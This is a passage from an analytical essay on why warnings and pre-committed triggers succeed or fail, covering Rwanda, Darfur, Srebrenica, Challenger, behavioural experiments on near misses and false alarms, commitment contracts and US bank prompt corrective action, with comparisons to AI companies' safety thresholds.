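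The United Nations inquiry criticised Annan and Riza for what they did after deciding that a raid was outside the mandate, not for the decision itself. The Council had deliberately weakened the force's role in collecting weapons, so they could reasonably read its resolution as ruling out a raid. But if the mandate did not allow the force to act on such a warning, the inquiry held, they should have told the Council that the mandate had a dangerous weakness and asked it to consider a change. They did not inform the Council, or even brief the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. An official who reads a rule narrowly in good faith, rather than as an excuse, has every reason to report the gap to the people who can close it.

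### From 2,500 troops to 270

On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. Within hours, soldiers and militiamen set up roadblocks and began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians. The next day soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers. As the informant had predicted, Belgium decided to withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the force, and it also campaigned for the UN to withdraw the rest. On 15 April the US instructed its diplomats to oppose keeping any UN presence in Rwanda, according to Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of declassified US papers for the National Security Archive. On 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270.

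About 2,000 people had taken refuge with Belgian UN troops at a technical school in Kigali, while militiamen waited outside. The Belgians withdrew on 11 April, and militiamen and Rwandan soldiers massacred many of the people left behind. The inquiry concluded that trusting the UN had, in some places, put civilians in greater danger.

The UN had also made a threat that may have encouraged the people it wanted to restrain. Before the genocide, Boutros-Ghali repeatedly told the Rwandan government that the peacekeepers would leave unless the parties made political progress. But the extremists wanted the peacekeepers to leave, and they could hope to bring that about by obstructing the peace process.

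The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops. By then several hundred thousand people were probably dead. Few governments offered soldiers, and those that did mostly wanted others to equip and pay for them. On 25 July, after the RPF had won the war and ended the genocide, the UN force still had only 550 troops. The deaths of US and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia the year before had made governments and UN officials wary of another such mission. The inquiry put the number of dead in Rwanda at about 800,000.

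### Avoiding the word

US officials worried early on about using the word "genocide". According to Ferroggiaro, a Pentagon paper of 1 May urged caution because State Department lawyers feared that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something". On 16 May a State Department lawyer wrote that there was little question that genocidal acts had occurred. Officials then asked Secretary of State Warren Christopher to let them say that genocide had occurred. On 21 May he approved a weaker wording, "acts of genocide have occurred". Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* recounts that a reporter asked the department's spokeswoman how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, and she replied that she was not in a position to answer. Christopher finally used the word without qualification on 10 June.

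Yet in the May memorandum, officials had found that neither wording created a legal obligation. They argued that avoiding the word "genocide" would damage US credibility with human rights groups and the public. That damage was growing, but the government still feared the political pressure that using the word would bring. Saying "acts of genocide" gave it some of the credibility while leaving it room to resist that pressure.

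Other governments did much the same. The Security Council's statement of 30 April nearly quoted the Convention's definition of genocide but did not use the word. In June, after China objected to using "genocide" by itself, the Council settled for "acts of genocide".

The UN inquiry's commissioners believed that states avoided the word "genocide" because they did not want to act. If so, avoiding the word was more a symptom of the failure to act than its cause, and forcing officials to say it might have achieved little. Alison Des Forges, a historian of central Africa, seemed to agree when she testified to Congress that May. She said that the killing was genocide, but that if she had to choose between saying the word and saving lives, she was for saving lives. *By Any Other Name* (Buchwald and Keith, 2019), a study of when and why the US government has called atrocities genocide, opens with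 her testimony.

### Darfur: a finding without consequences

The US government behaved quite differently over Darfur. Rebels took up arms there in 2003, and the Sudanese government responded by backing Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, which attacked African civilians. In July 2004 the State Department sent a team to interview refugees in neighboring Chad. Three-quarters of the 1,136 people interviewed said that Sudanese soldiers had taken part in attacks. On 9 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee, in testimony published as *The Crisis in Darfur* (2004), that genocide had occurred and might still be going on, and that the Sudanese government and the Janjaweed were responsible. He then said that "no new action is dictated by this determination".

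The activist Eric Reeves attacked this narrow reading in *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004). It meant, he wrote, that the United States had met its duty to prevent genocide by carrying on as before and referring the matter to the UN. Powell argued that his government was already doing what it could. It had given $211 million in aid and was helping to pay for an African Union mission to monitor a ceasefire. But that mission had only 125 monitors and 305 soldiers, in a region that Powell compared in size to 80 percent of Texas.

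The finding had some effect, mostly on efforts to punish the perpetrators. Powell invoked an article of the Convention that lets a country ask UN bodies to take whatever action they consider appropriate, and he called for an investigation. A UN commission reported in 2005 that the atrocities were horrific but that it lacked enough evidence to call them genocide. It added that other crimes could be just as serious. The Security Council then referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court, but none of these steps brought many more soldiers to protect the villages from the Janjaweed.

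Buchwald and Keith explain why Powell could use the word "genocide" when Christopher had avoided it. President George W. Bush's administration was not resisting pressure to take action it did not want to take, and Powell had signalled that he would make the finding if the facts supported it. By then, more people also understood that US lawyers did not think the Genocide Convention imposed particular duties in foreign countries. The finding had become easy to make because officials no longer believed that much would follow from it.

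The UN's members tried to strengthen the promise in 2005 by unanimously adopting the Responsibility to Protect, under which other countries must be prepared to act together if a state manifestly fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Scholars disagree about whether it has changed much. Ledbury's *Preventing Mass Atrocities Through Early Warning* reports that Aidan Hehir calls it a "hollow norm" that is popular because it demands so little of governments, while others, including Gareth Evans and Ramesh Thakur, defend its importance. If Hehir is right, widespread agreement to a trigger may even be a reason to suspect that it does not bind anyone.

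The standard of proof also makes genocide harder to prevent. Killers rarely announce that they intend to destroy a group, so officials have to infer it. The International Court of Justice will hold a state responsible only if intent is the only reasonable inference from its conduct. This standard is sensible for a court but a poor basis for prevention, because conclusive evidence may not exist until the crime is complete. The US government took about six weeks to acknowledge genocide in Rwanda, around five months in Darfur and up to sixteen months in areas held by the Islamic State.

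In Kosovo in 1999, US officials said there were "indicators of genocide", which let them acknowledge the risk without proving the crime. Buchwald and Keith recommend using such wording more often. It works like the buffer in an AI safety framework. But the wording may not have produced the response in Kosovo, because NATO governments were willing to bomb Serbian forces anyway, which made it easier for officials to speak freely.

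### Srebrenica and El Fasher

The UN had promised to protect Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, but made it hard for anyone to order that protection. The Security Council declared the town a safe area in April 1993 and soon authorised air power to support the peacekeepers there. UN planners estimated that deterring attacks on Bosnia's six safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council settled for 7,600. Under the "dual key" arrangement, both the UN and NATO had to approve any air attack. Requests from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica also had to pass through several UN headquarters. As Bosnian Serb troops advanced in July 1995, UN commanders refused or delayed requests for air support. NATO planes dropped their first bombs on 11 July, the day the town fell. Bosnian Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

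Any office in that chain could stop the response, but none could order it alone. Requiring several approvals protects against rash uses of force, but it makes doing nothing the default. In his 1999 report on Srebrenica, Annan, by then Secretary-General, accepted that the UN had failed the town's people through error and misjudgement.

Darfur suffered another widely predicted massacre in October 2025. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, had besieged El Fasher for about eighteen months. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege in June 2024, but four months later Secretary-General António Guterres said that conditions did not exist for a UN force to protect Sudan's civilians. UN officials and aid groups warned repeatedly of mass killing if the city fell, and Yale University researchers used satellite images to track the earth walls that the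 besiegers were building around it. The city fell on 26 October 2025, and mass killings followed. In February 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. Officials had good information and generally believed it, but no government had committed to any particular response if the besiegers ignored the Council.

The UN has reviewed its own conduct in other crises and found some of the same faults more than once. In 2012, an internal panel reported on the final months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, when the army shelled areas crowded with civilians. UN staff had collected casualty figures but didn't publish them, partly because they feared the government would stop them from delivering aid. The panel called this a systemic failure. In 2019, the Guatemalan diplomat Gert Rosenthal reviewed the UN's work in Myanmar, whose army had driven more than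 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country. He also found systemic failures, because some officials favored quiet diplomacy, others favored public criticism, and they had not agreed on a common strategy. The UN had introduced reforms between the two reviews, but knowing about its earlier failures was evidently not enough to prevent new ones.

### Why some warnings persuade

George and Holl suggested in 1997 that leaders have a motive to doubt a warning when accepting it would force an unwelcome decision. That motive does not explain why the same leaders listen to some warnings and ignore others. Chiara De Franco, who studied this question with Meyer and Otto, sums up her research on seven conflicts in an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022). She argues that a warning is an attempt to persuade a particular person, and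 that many organisations wrongly treat it as a transfer of information.

In her account, persuasive warnings are clear and specific, and they explain why the danger matters to the recipient. They also tend to come from someone the recipient trusts, often an experienced official who knows whom to approach and when. None of the organisations she studied, which included the US and British governments, the UN and the European Union, had adequate ways for warners and decision-makers to meet regularly and talk openly. A legalistic culture can discourage analysts from warning of genocide even when that is the right warning to give, and those who do may risk their careers. Earlier warnings are not always better, because officials dealing with current crises may have no time to consider one expected next year.

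Judged this way, Dallaire's cable had weaknesses. It was specific, but he sent it only to the UN's military adviser, and the inquiry thought he should have addressed it to more senior officials as well. He had no intelligence unit to assess the informant. His superiors also seem to have distrusted his judgement. Dobbs notes that a UN spokesman later said they felt Dallaire had to be kept "on a leash".

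Better communication helps only to a point. Victor Okorie, in the same collection as De Franco's essay, expects clear warnings to move people who have no stake in the outcome. He thinks those who warn face a much harder task when powerful people have economic or political reasons to let the violence continue.

Statistical forecasts can avoid some of the doubts about informants, but they produce many false alarms. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, defined as more than 1,000 deaths within a year or less. In the project's own tests, about two in three countries where a mass killing later began had ranked in the top 30 in a given year. Only one or two begin in a typical year, so most of the 30 are false alarms for that year. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*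 (Zapata, 2021) summarises a seminar at which experts advised making such lists as long as policymakers could handle, but no longer, because officials would dismiss longer ones.

Any threshold also leaves out cases that look much like those it includes. Håvard Hegre, who works on a rival forecasting system, points out that a threshold of 1,000 deaths in 2020 would include the fighting in northern Nigeria but exclude the conflicts in Mali and Burkina Faso. He would rather forecast the number of deaths each month, with a range of uncertainty, and let users choose their own threshold. That gives officials more information, but also more freedom to choose a threshold that lets them do nothing. If the forecast is meant to trigger a response, it would be safer to fix the threshold beforehand.

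### Would a faster response have worked?

In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), the political scientist Alan Kuperman disputed most accounts of Rwanda, which hold that the warnings were clear and that governments lacked the will to act. He estimated that about 500,000 Tutsi were killed, many of them in the first few weeks. In his view, President Bill Clinton could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April, and a large force would then have needed weeks to fly into the landlocked country. Kuperman calculated that even an ambitious intervention would have saved only about 125,000 of the victims, or a quarter.

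His critics dispute both the date and the time needed. Des Forges replied that officials had good information much earlier. She also argued that because leaders in Kigali directed the killing, a smaller force that confronted them quickly could have stopped much of it. The US papers partly support her. On 11 April, as Ferroggiaro records, Pentagon analysts predicted hundreds of thousands of deaths if the peace process failed. Belgium, France and Italy also landed troops within days of the crash to rescue foreigners, so a rapid deployment was possible. The UN inquiry concluded that even 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. But that must mean capable soldiers. Dallaire's force had five roadworthy armored vehicles, and on 8 April most of its units had only one or two days of drinking water.

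Kuperman seems right that the evidence was more mixed than it looks now. On 2 March Dallaire told ambassadors that he discounted suggestions of an ethnic motive for recent killings in Kigali. But the Pentagon's forecast, though not proof, was a credible warning, and it came nine days before Kuperman's date. If, as he estimates, a force that arrives after the killing starts can save only a minority, governments need to act while the evidence is still uncertain. Kuperman also thought that strengthening the peacekeepers months earlier might have prevented the genocide. Belgium's foreign minister had asked for a stronger mandate in February 1994, and the UN inquiry found no sign that anyone gave the proposal serious attention.

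### Warnings that people acted on

Studying only genocides makes ignored warnings look more common, and more obviously right, than they were. A researcher who used the Early Warning Project's lists but looked only at countries where mass killing began would find, in about two-thirds of cases, an accurate warning that governments had failed to heed. The study would leave out the 28 or 29 countries on the same year's list where no new mass killing began. In most of these countries, probably none would have begun that year anyway, though in a few somebody may have prevented one. From the outside, a successful response looks just like a false alarm. Participants in the seminar that Zapata described asked whether forecasting methods could detect such successes.

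Macedonia is the best-known possible case of successful prevention. In late 1992, with war in neighboring Bosnia, Macedonia's president asked the UN for peacekeepers, and the Security Council sent them before any fighting had started in the country. It was the UN's first purely preventive deployment. About 1,000 troops, including several hundred Americans, watched the borders with Serbia and Albania, and the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo did not spread into Macedonia while they were there. The troops may have deterred an attack, or perhaps nobody was planning one. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension, saying the country was stable, though diplomats generally blamed Macedonia's recent decision to recognize Taiwan. Ethnic Albanian rebels began an insurgency two years later.

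Unusual conditions made this response easier. The government wanted the troops, they had little fighting to fear, and the mission was small and cheap. Governments have also responded to warnings in more modest ways. One seminar participant said that a risk assessment of Burundi helped the US government send resources there more quickly when violence broke out in 2015. These examples suggest that warnings can work when the response is cheap and somebody has prepared it, but they provide less evidence about what governments do when the response is expensive.

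### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Some of these failures could happen inside an AI company almost unchanged. A safety team might decide in good faith that a test result falls just short of a threshold, as Annan and Riza decided that a raid fell outside the mandate. The inquiry's criticism would apply if the team did not tell the company's leaders that the threshold missed a serious danger. A company could also announce safeguards that it has not built, much as the Council authorised 5,500 troops that no government had provided. It would recreate the dual key if it required several executives to agree to stop but none to agree to continue.

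AI companies have different motives from most of the governments that ignored Rwanda, though. Those governments were bystanders. They had not armed the militia, and they gained little by staying out beyond avoiding the expense and danger of stopping the killing. France was a partial exception, as a former patron and arms supplier of Habyarimana's regime. An AI company creates the danger it is testing for and earns money by continuing. De Franco's advice about clear messages and trusted messengers may help if the executives have misunderstood the evidence, but it will help less if they understand it and have a financial reason to discount it, which is closer to the situation Okorie describes.

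When UN officials warned Habyarimana, they asked him to investigate supporters of the political movement he led and to report on what he had done. An AI company that assesses its own models is also reporting on itself. The moral difference is enormous, since the companies are not trying to harm anyone and their staff often raise concerns themselves. But outsiders who rely on such a report need a way to check it and a plan for what to do if it never arrives.

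A company also has advantages that the UN lacked. It can stop its own training run without an airlift or a Security Council vote, so Kuperman's objection about delay has little force until someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. Companies also test new models several times a year, whereas new mass killings are rare. If companies recorded every alarm, including those that came to nothing, they could learn fairly quickly how often their alarms are false.

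## Experiments on how people treat warnings and keep commitments

In an experiment, researchers can give people different versions of the same warning and compare what they do. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, so nobody can find out how UN officials would have reacted to a clearer cable from Dallaire, or to the same cable after a string of false alarms. But most participants in these experiments have been students or members of the public making small or imaginary decisions, and nobody seems to have run one on the leaders of AI companies. The results are therefore better evidence of which mistakes people tend to make than of how often those leaders will make them.

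### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, largely because of luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version and failed in another. In a third, a flaw the manager had not investigated caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after this near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure.

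In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course, such as waiting out a storm on Mars or driving a rover through it. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier course more often than others. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, after several alarming incidents without serious harm, an AI company's executives might become more comfortable with a risk even if the company's written estimate of it stayed the same.

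Relaxing somewhat after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a flaw is equally likely to destroy 1% or 10% of flights, so they put the risk at 5.5%. One safe flight should lower their estimate, but only to about 5.3%. If the flight came back with unexpected damage, they should probably raise their estimate.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied reactions to storms and floods in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk professionals and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss. Experience with risk does not seem to protect people from this mistake.

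However, how people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In an article for PreventionWeb, the researchers explain that people can take a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city as proof either that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, likewise found that a near miss made people less careful if it had done no harm, but not if they heard about salient damage. People who heard about harmless near misses became more optimistic in general, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions.

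These findings support Gwern's view that people can explain away a warning shot, but they also suggest that whoever writes the incident report has some influence over whether people do. For example, the writer could accurately describe the same event as "our monitoring caught the model" or "the model got past two of our three safeguards."

### False alarms

Repeated false alarms might also make people less careful. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?* If false alarms made people ignore warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people in places that have had more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found this pattern in US data from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other differences, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase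 in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%.

This study is observational, so places with many false alarms might also differ in ways the controls missed. It also measured casualties, not whether people took shelter. Lim and colleagues asked people about sheltering in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. They found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents did not know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But these surveys rely on self-reports, and other survey research has found that people in counties with more false alarms respond less.

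An experiment can vary the number of false alarms and hold everything else constant. In LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Students who did well could win a few real dollars. A computer advised most participants when to salt, and LeClerc varied the false alarms by changing the chance of freezing at which it advised salting. The study had 354 participants after LeClerc excluded 34 people, mostly because they seemed not to take the task seriously.

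| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants' decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of a control group that saw only a temperature forecast. Participants trusted the computer less when it gave more false alarms, and they followed it less at the 10% threshold than at 20% or 30%. But compliance also fell at the 40% threshold, perhaps because the computer had missed so many freezes. Participants trusted the 40% version most on average, even though following its advice would have lost them the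 most money. An AI company that judged its tests by how much its staff trusted them could likewise rate a poor test highly.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that telling people how likely a freeze was helped more than cutting false alarms. At the 20% threshold, adding the probability to the advice reduced the expected cost of participants' decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night, and participants followed the advice more often. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold to 30%, without giving the probability, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

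Evaluation teams at AI companies could likewise report a probability along with their verdict on whether a model meets a threshold. The experiment can't show how executives would react, though. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous models, about 84% of positive results were false alarms, well above the highest rate LeClerc tried. His participants also found out the next morning whether the road had frozen, whereas a company that adds safeguards after a positive result may never learn whether the model was dangerous.

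### Continuing after bad news

By the time a test shows danger, a company's leaders have usually spent a great deal on the model and defended it in public. Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or chosen it. In the best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to imagine that they were executives. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw the divisions' results for the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups, whose division had done well or had been chosen by someone else, each gave it less than $10 million on average.

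Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had, and found no escalation. Their participants gave more money to the division that looked more promising. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice, since writing a justification could also help people remember what they had read. Executives normally have to justify big investments, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

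Other results are mixed. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study whose plan was published before data collection, partially supported Staw's findings. The replication database in FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the failed Polish attempt and a study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). That study tested whether handing the decision to someone else reduces escalation, and its results were mixed.

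There is more support for the simpler claim that people who have already spent money or time on a project are more likely to continue it. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 review of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues, found strong evidence of this. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one. If past spending matters more than who made the decision, a company would gain more by setting its triggers before it has spent much on a model than by giving the decision to a new executive.

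Leaders may also continue because other people admire them for it. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 US adults, who judged people deciding whether to invest more in something. When those people had already invested, participants rated the ones who escalated as more competent, warm and confident than the ones who stopped. The pattern reversed when there was no prior investment. An executive who expects the board or investors to react this way has a reason to continue even if past spending does not bias their own judgement.

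### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Managers had known about problems with the seals since 1977, according to Motherboard's *how mistakes were made*, which draws on a presidential commission's report. Boosters from earlier flights had come back with damaged rings, but the damage had never been bad enough to cause a disaster. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, classified the problem as "an acceptable flight risk".

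NASA also had a written trigger. In 1985, after gas burned all the way through one ring on a flight that landed safely, officials imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. The commission found that the booster manager waived it for six flights in a row and that Challenger then flew with no recorded waiver. The senior officials who approved the launch testified that they had not known about the constraint. Waivers were easy for the manager to grant, and each time he could point to more safe flights.

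On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the forecast was much colder than on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it. One of the engineers later testified that they had been in the strange position of having to prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of proving that it was safe, as they normally did.

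After years of studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which each step looked reasonable to the people involved. When a flight returned with unexpected O-ring damage, engineers investigated, calculated that the rings could survive even more, and reclassified that amount of damage as acceptable. The next time, they compared the damage with the new standard instead of the original design, which had allowed for none.

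An AI company could do something similar if it judged each new model against the last one it had released safely. If every model were slightly more dangerous than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming. Vaughan's account suggests that careful procedures and honest staff may not prevent this, because NASA had both. But she studied one organisation after a disaster, so her work cannot show how often organisations accept a deviation and turn out to be right.

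Hindsight also makes Challenger's warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who knew how it ended judged that outcome more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Vaughan found that the signs of danger reached NASA mixed with reassuring ones. Many flights had no damage, and one flight with damage had launched at 75°F, so the engineers could not clearly show that cold was the cause.

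On the night before the launch, the engineers and managers looked mainly at flights with damaged rings. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four of the coldest launches and on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Even without that comparison, the warning was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, although it didn't prove that the rings would fail. The delay would probably have been short, and the alternative was to launch in conditions that nobody had tested.

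### Penalties people impose on themselves

The manager who waived the launch constraint lost nothing by doing so. Economists have tested stronger commitments, in which people agree in advance to lose money or access to it. These trials involve real behavior over several months and are closer than a ten-minute questionnaire to an AI company's promise, although the participants are still individuals rather than companies.

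*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract to help smokers in the Philippines quit. Smokers who accepted deposited money in a bank account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If the test was clean, the bank returned the money. If not, the bank gave it to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract accepted. After six months, smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in a control group. That average includes the 89% who refused. If the offer did nothing for them, the contract raised the pass rate of those who signed by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). Even so, most of the people who signed did not pass at six months. The difference between the offer and control groups was still there in surprise tests after a year.

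A milder commitment attracted more people. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied another group of bank customers in the Philippines and offered some of them an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount that the customer chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only special feature was the restriction. About 28% of those offered the account opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. More people may have accepted this commitment because they only lost access to their money for a while, whereas the smokers could lose theirs for good. The comparison is rough, because the two trials offered different products to different people.

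Halpern and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2015, with 2,538 employees of a US pharmacy chain and their relatives and friends. They offered some smokers a reward of about $800 for quitting. They asked others to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back along with $650 if they quit. The reward was accepted by 90% of those offered it, and the deposit by only about 14%. After six months, 15.7% of all those offered rewards had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits and 6% of people who got only the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either scheme, the researchers estimated that the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

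People can refuse a deposit for reasons other than weak will. Some smokers may not have had the money, and others may have judged correctly that they would fail and lose it. A company might likewise refuse a binding promise because it fears having to stop over a faulty test. But the low take-up among smokers makes it more surprising that sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at once. Perhaps the companies expected to lose little by breaking their word, or gained more by signing than the smokers did.

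The smokers' contract was also hard to reinterpret. The bank held the money, and a smoker could not argue that a positive urine test fell just short of the threshold. AI companies have no test that reliable for most of the dangers in their frameworks, but they could still let an outside party hold a deposit and interpret the test results.

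## How automatic triggers have worked in banking, famine relief, public budgets and medical trials

Governments, relief agencies and medical researchers have tried on a much larger scale what the Philippine bank did for smokers. They agree on a measurement and a consequence in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether things are bad enough. Some of these triggers have worked for decades. Others looked just as strict on paper but have had little effect, or took effect too late to help.

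### Banking

In the 1980s, US regulators often let failing banks stay open, hoping the banks would recover. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), regulators preferred to work informally with banks, but in about half the cases this did not raise the bank's capital or correct the cause of the problem.

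Later that year Congress took away much of the regulators' discretion. Its rules, called prompt corrective action, depend on a bank's capital, roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everything it owed. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits. The table shows two of the ratios and the main consequences. The ratios come from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, an online edition of the current regulations. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops into the lower category.

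| Category | Capital as a share of assets weighted by risk | Core capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Must stop dividends, limit growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
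| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Must also limit executives' pay, and regulators must take further action, such as ordering it to raise capital or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must take it over within 90 days, with limited exceptions |

The exceptions are hard to use. Under the U.S. Code, a regulator that wants an alternative to taking over a critically undercapitalised bank must explain in writing why that would work better and get the FDIC to agree. The decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator can keep it open only if the bank meets several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail. The FDIC's consent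 is a meaningful check because its insurance fund pays if the delay turns out badly. When a failure costs the fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of these rules, and regulators mostly met the 90-day deadline. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve counted 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. They also closed banks in better condition than those that failed between 1980 and 1994. One quarter before failure, the median bank had equity worth 1.76% of its assets, while the median bank in the earlier period already owed more than it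 owned.

But the rules largely failed to protect the insurance fund, which was their purpose. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Each of these failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules, and their median loss was similar, at 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to rule out chance.

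The main problem was that capital fell too late. Bad loans reduce a bank's capital only when the bank admits that borrowers will not repay, and banks report their own figures. When independent advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median valuation was 36% below the bank's own figure. Of 108 failed banks that the Offices of Inspector General examined, 20 fell directly from well or adequately capitalised to critically undercapitalised.

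Examiners had usually noticed the trouble much earlier. Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks in one group of 252 on a watch list, typically 631 days before they failed. They still found it hard to restrain risky behavior while it was profitable, as they had in the 1980s. An AI company's safety staff could have the same difficulty with a model that is selling well and has not yet crossed any written threshold.

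The capital trigger raised few false alarms, partly because it came so late. Of the 569 banks that crossed it, only 30 were open and in reasonable health at the end of September 2010. Other measures would have given earlier warning. GAO built a model that also used the quality of a bank's loans, its earnings and its ready cash. Using figures from early 2008, the model gave the banks that later failed without triggering the rules about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. *When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimated that delays in closing 433 banks cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the total cost of closing them. Under the paper's stricter measure of capital, the banks had crossed the 2% line 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them, according to Florida Atlantic University. These estimates benefit from hindsight, because researchers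 chose the measures already knowing which banks had failed.

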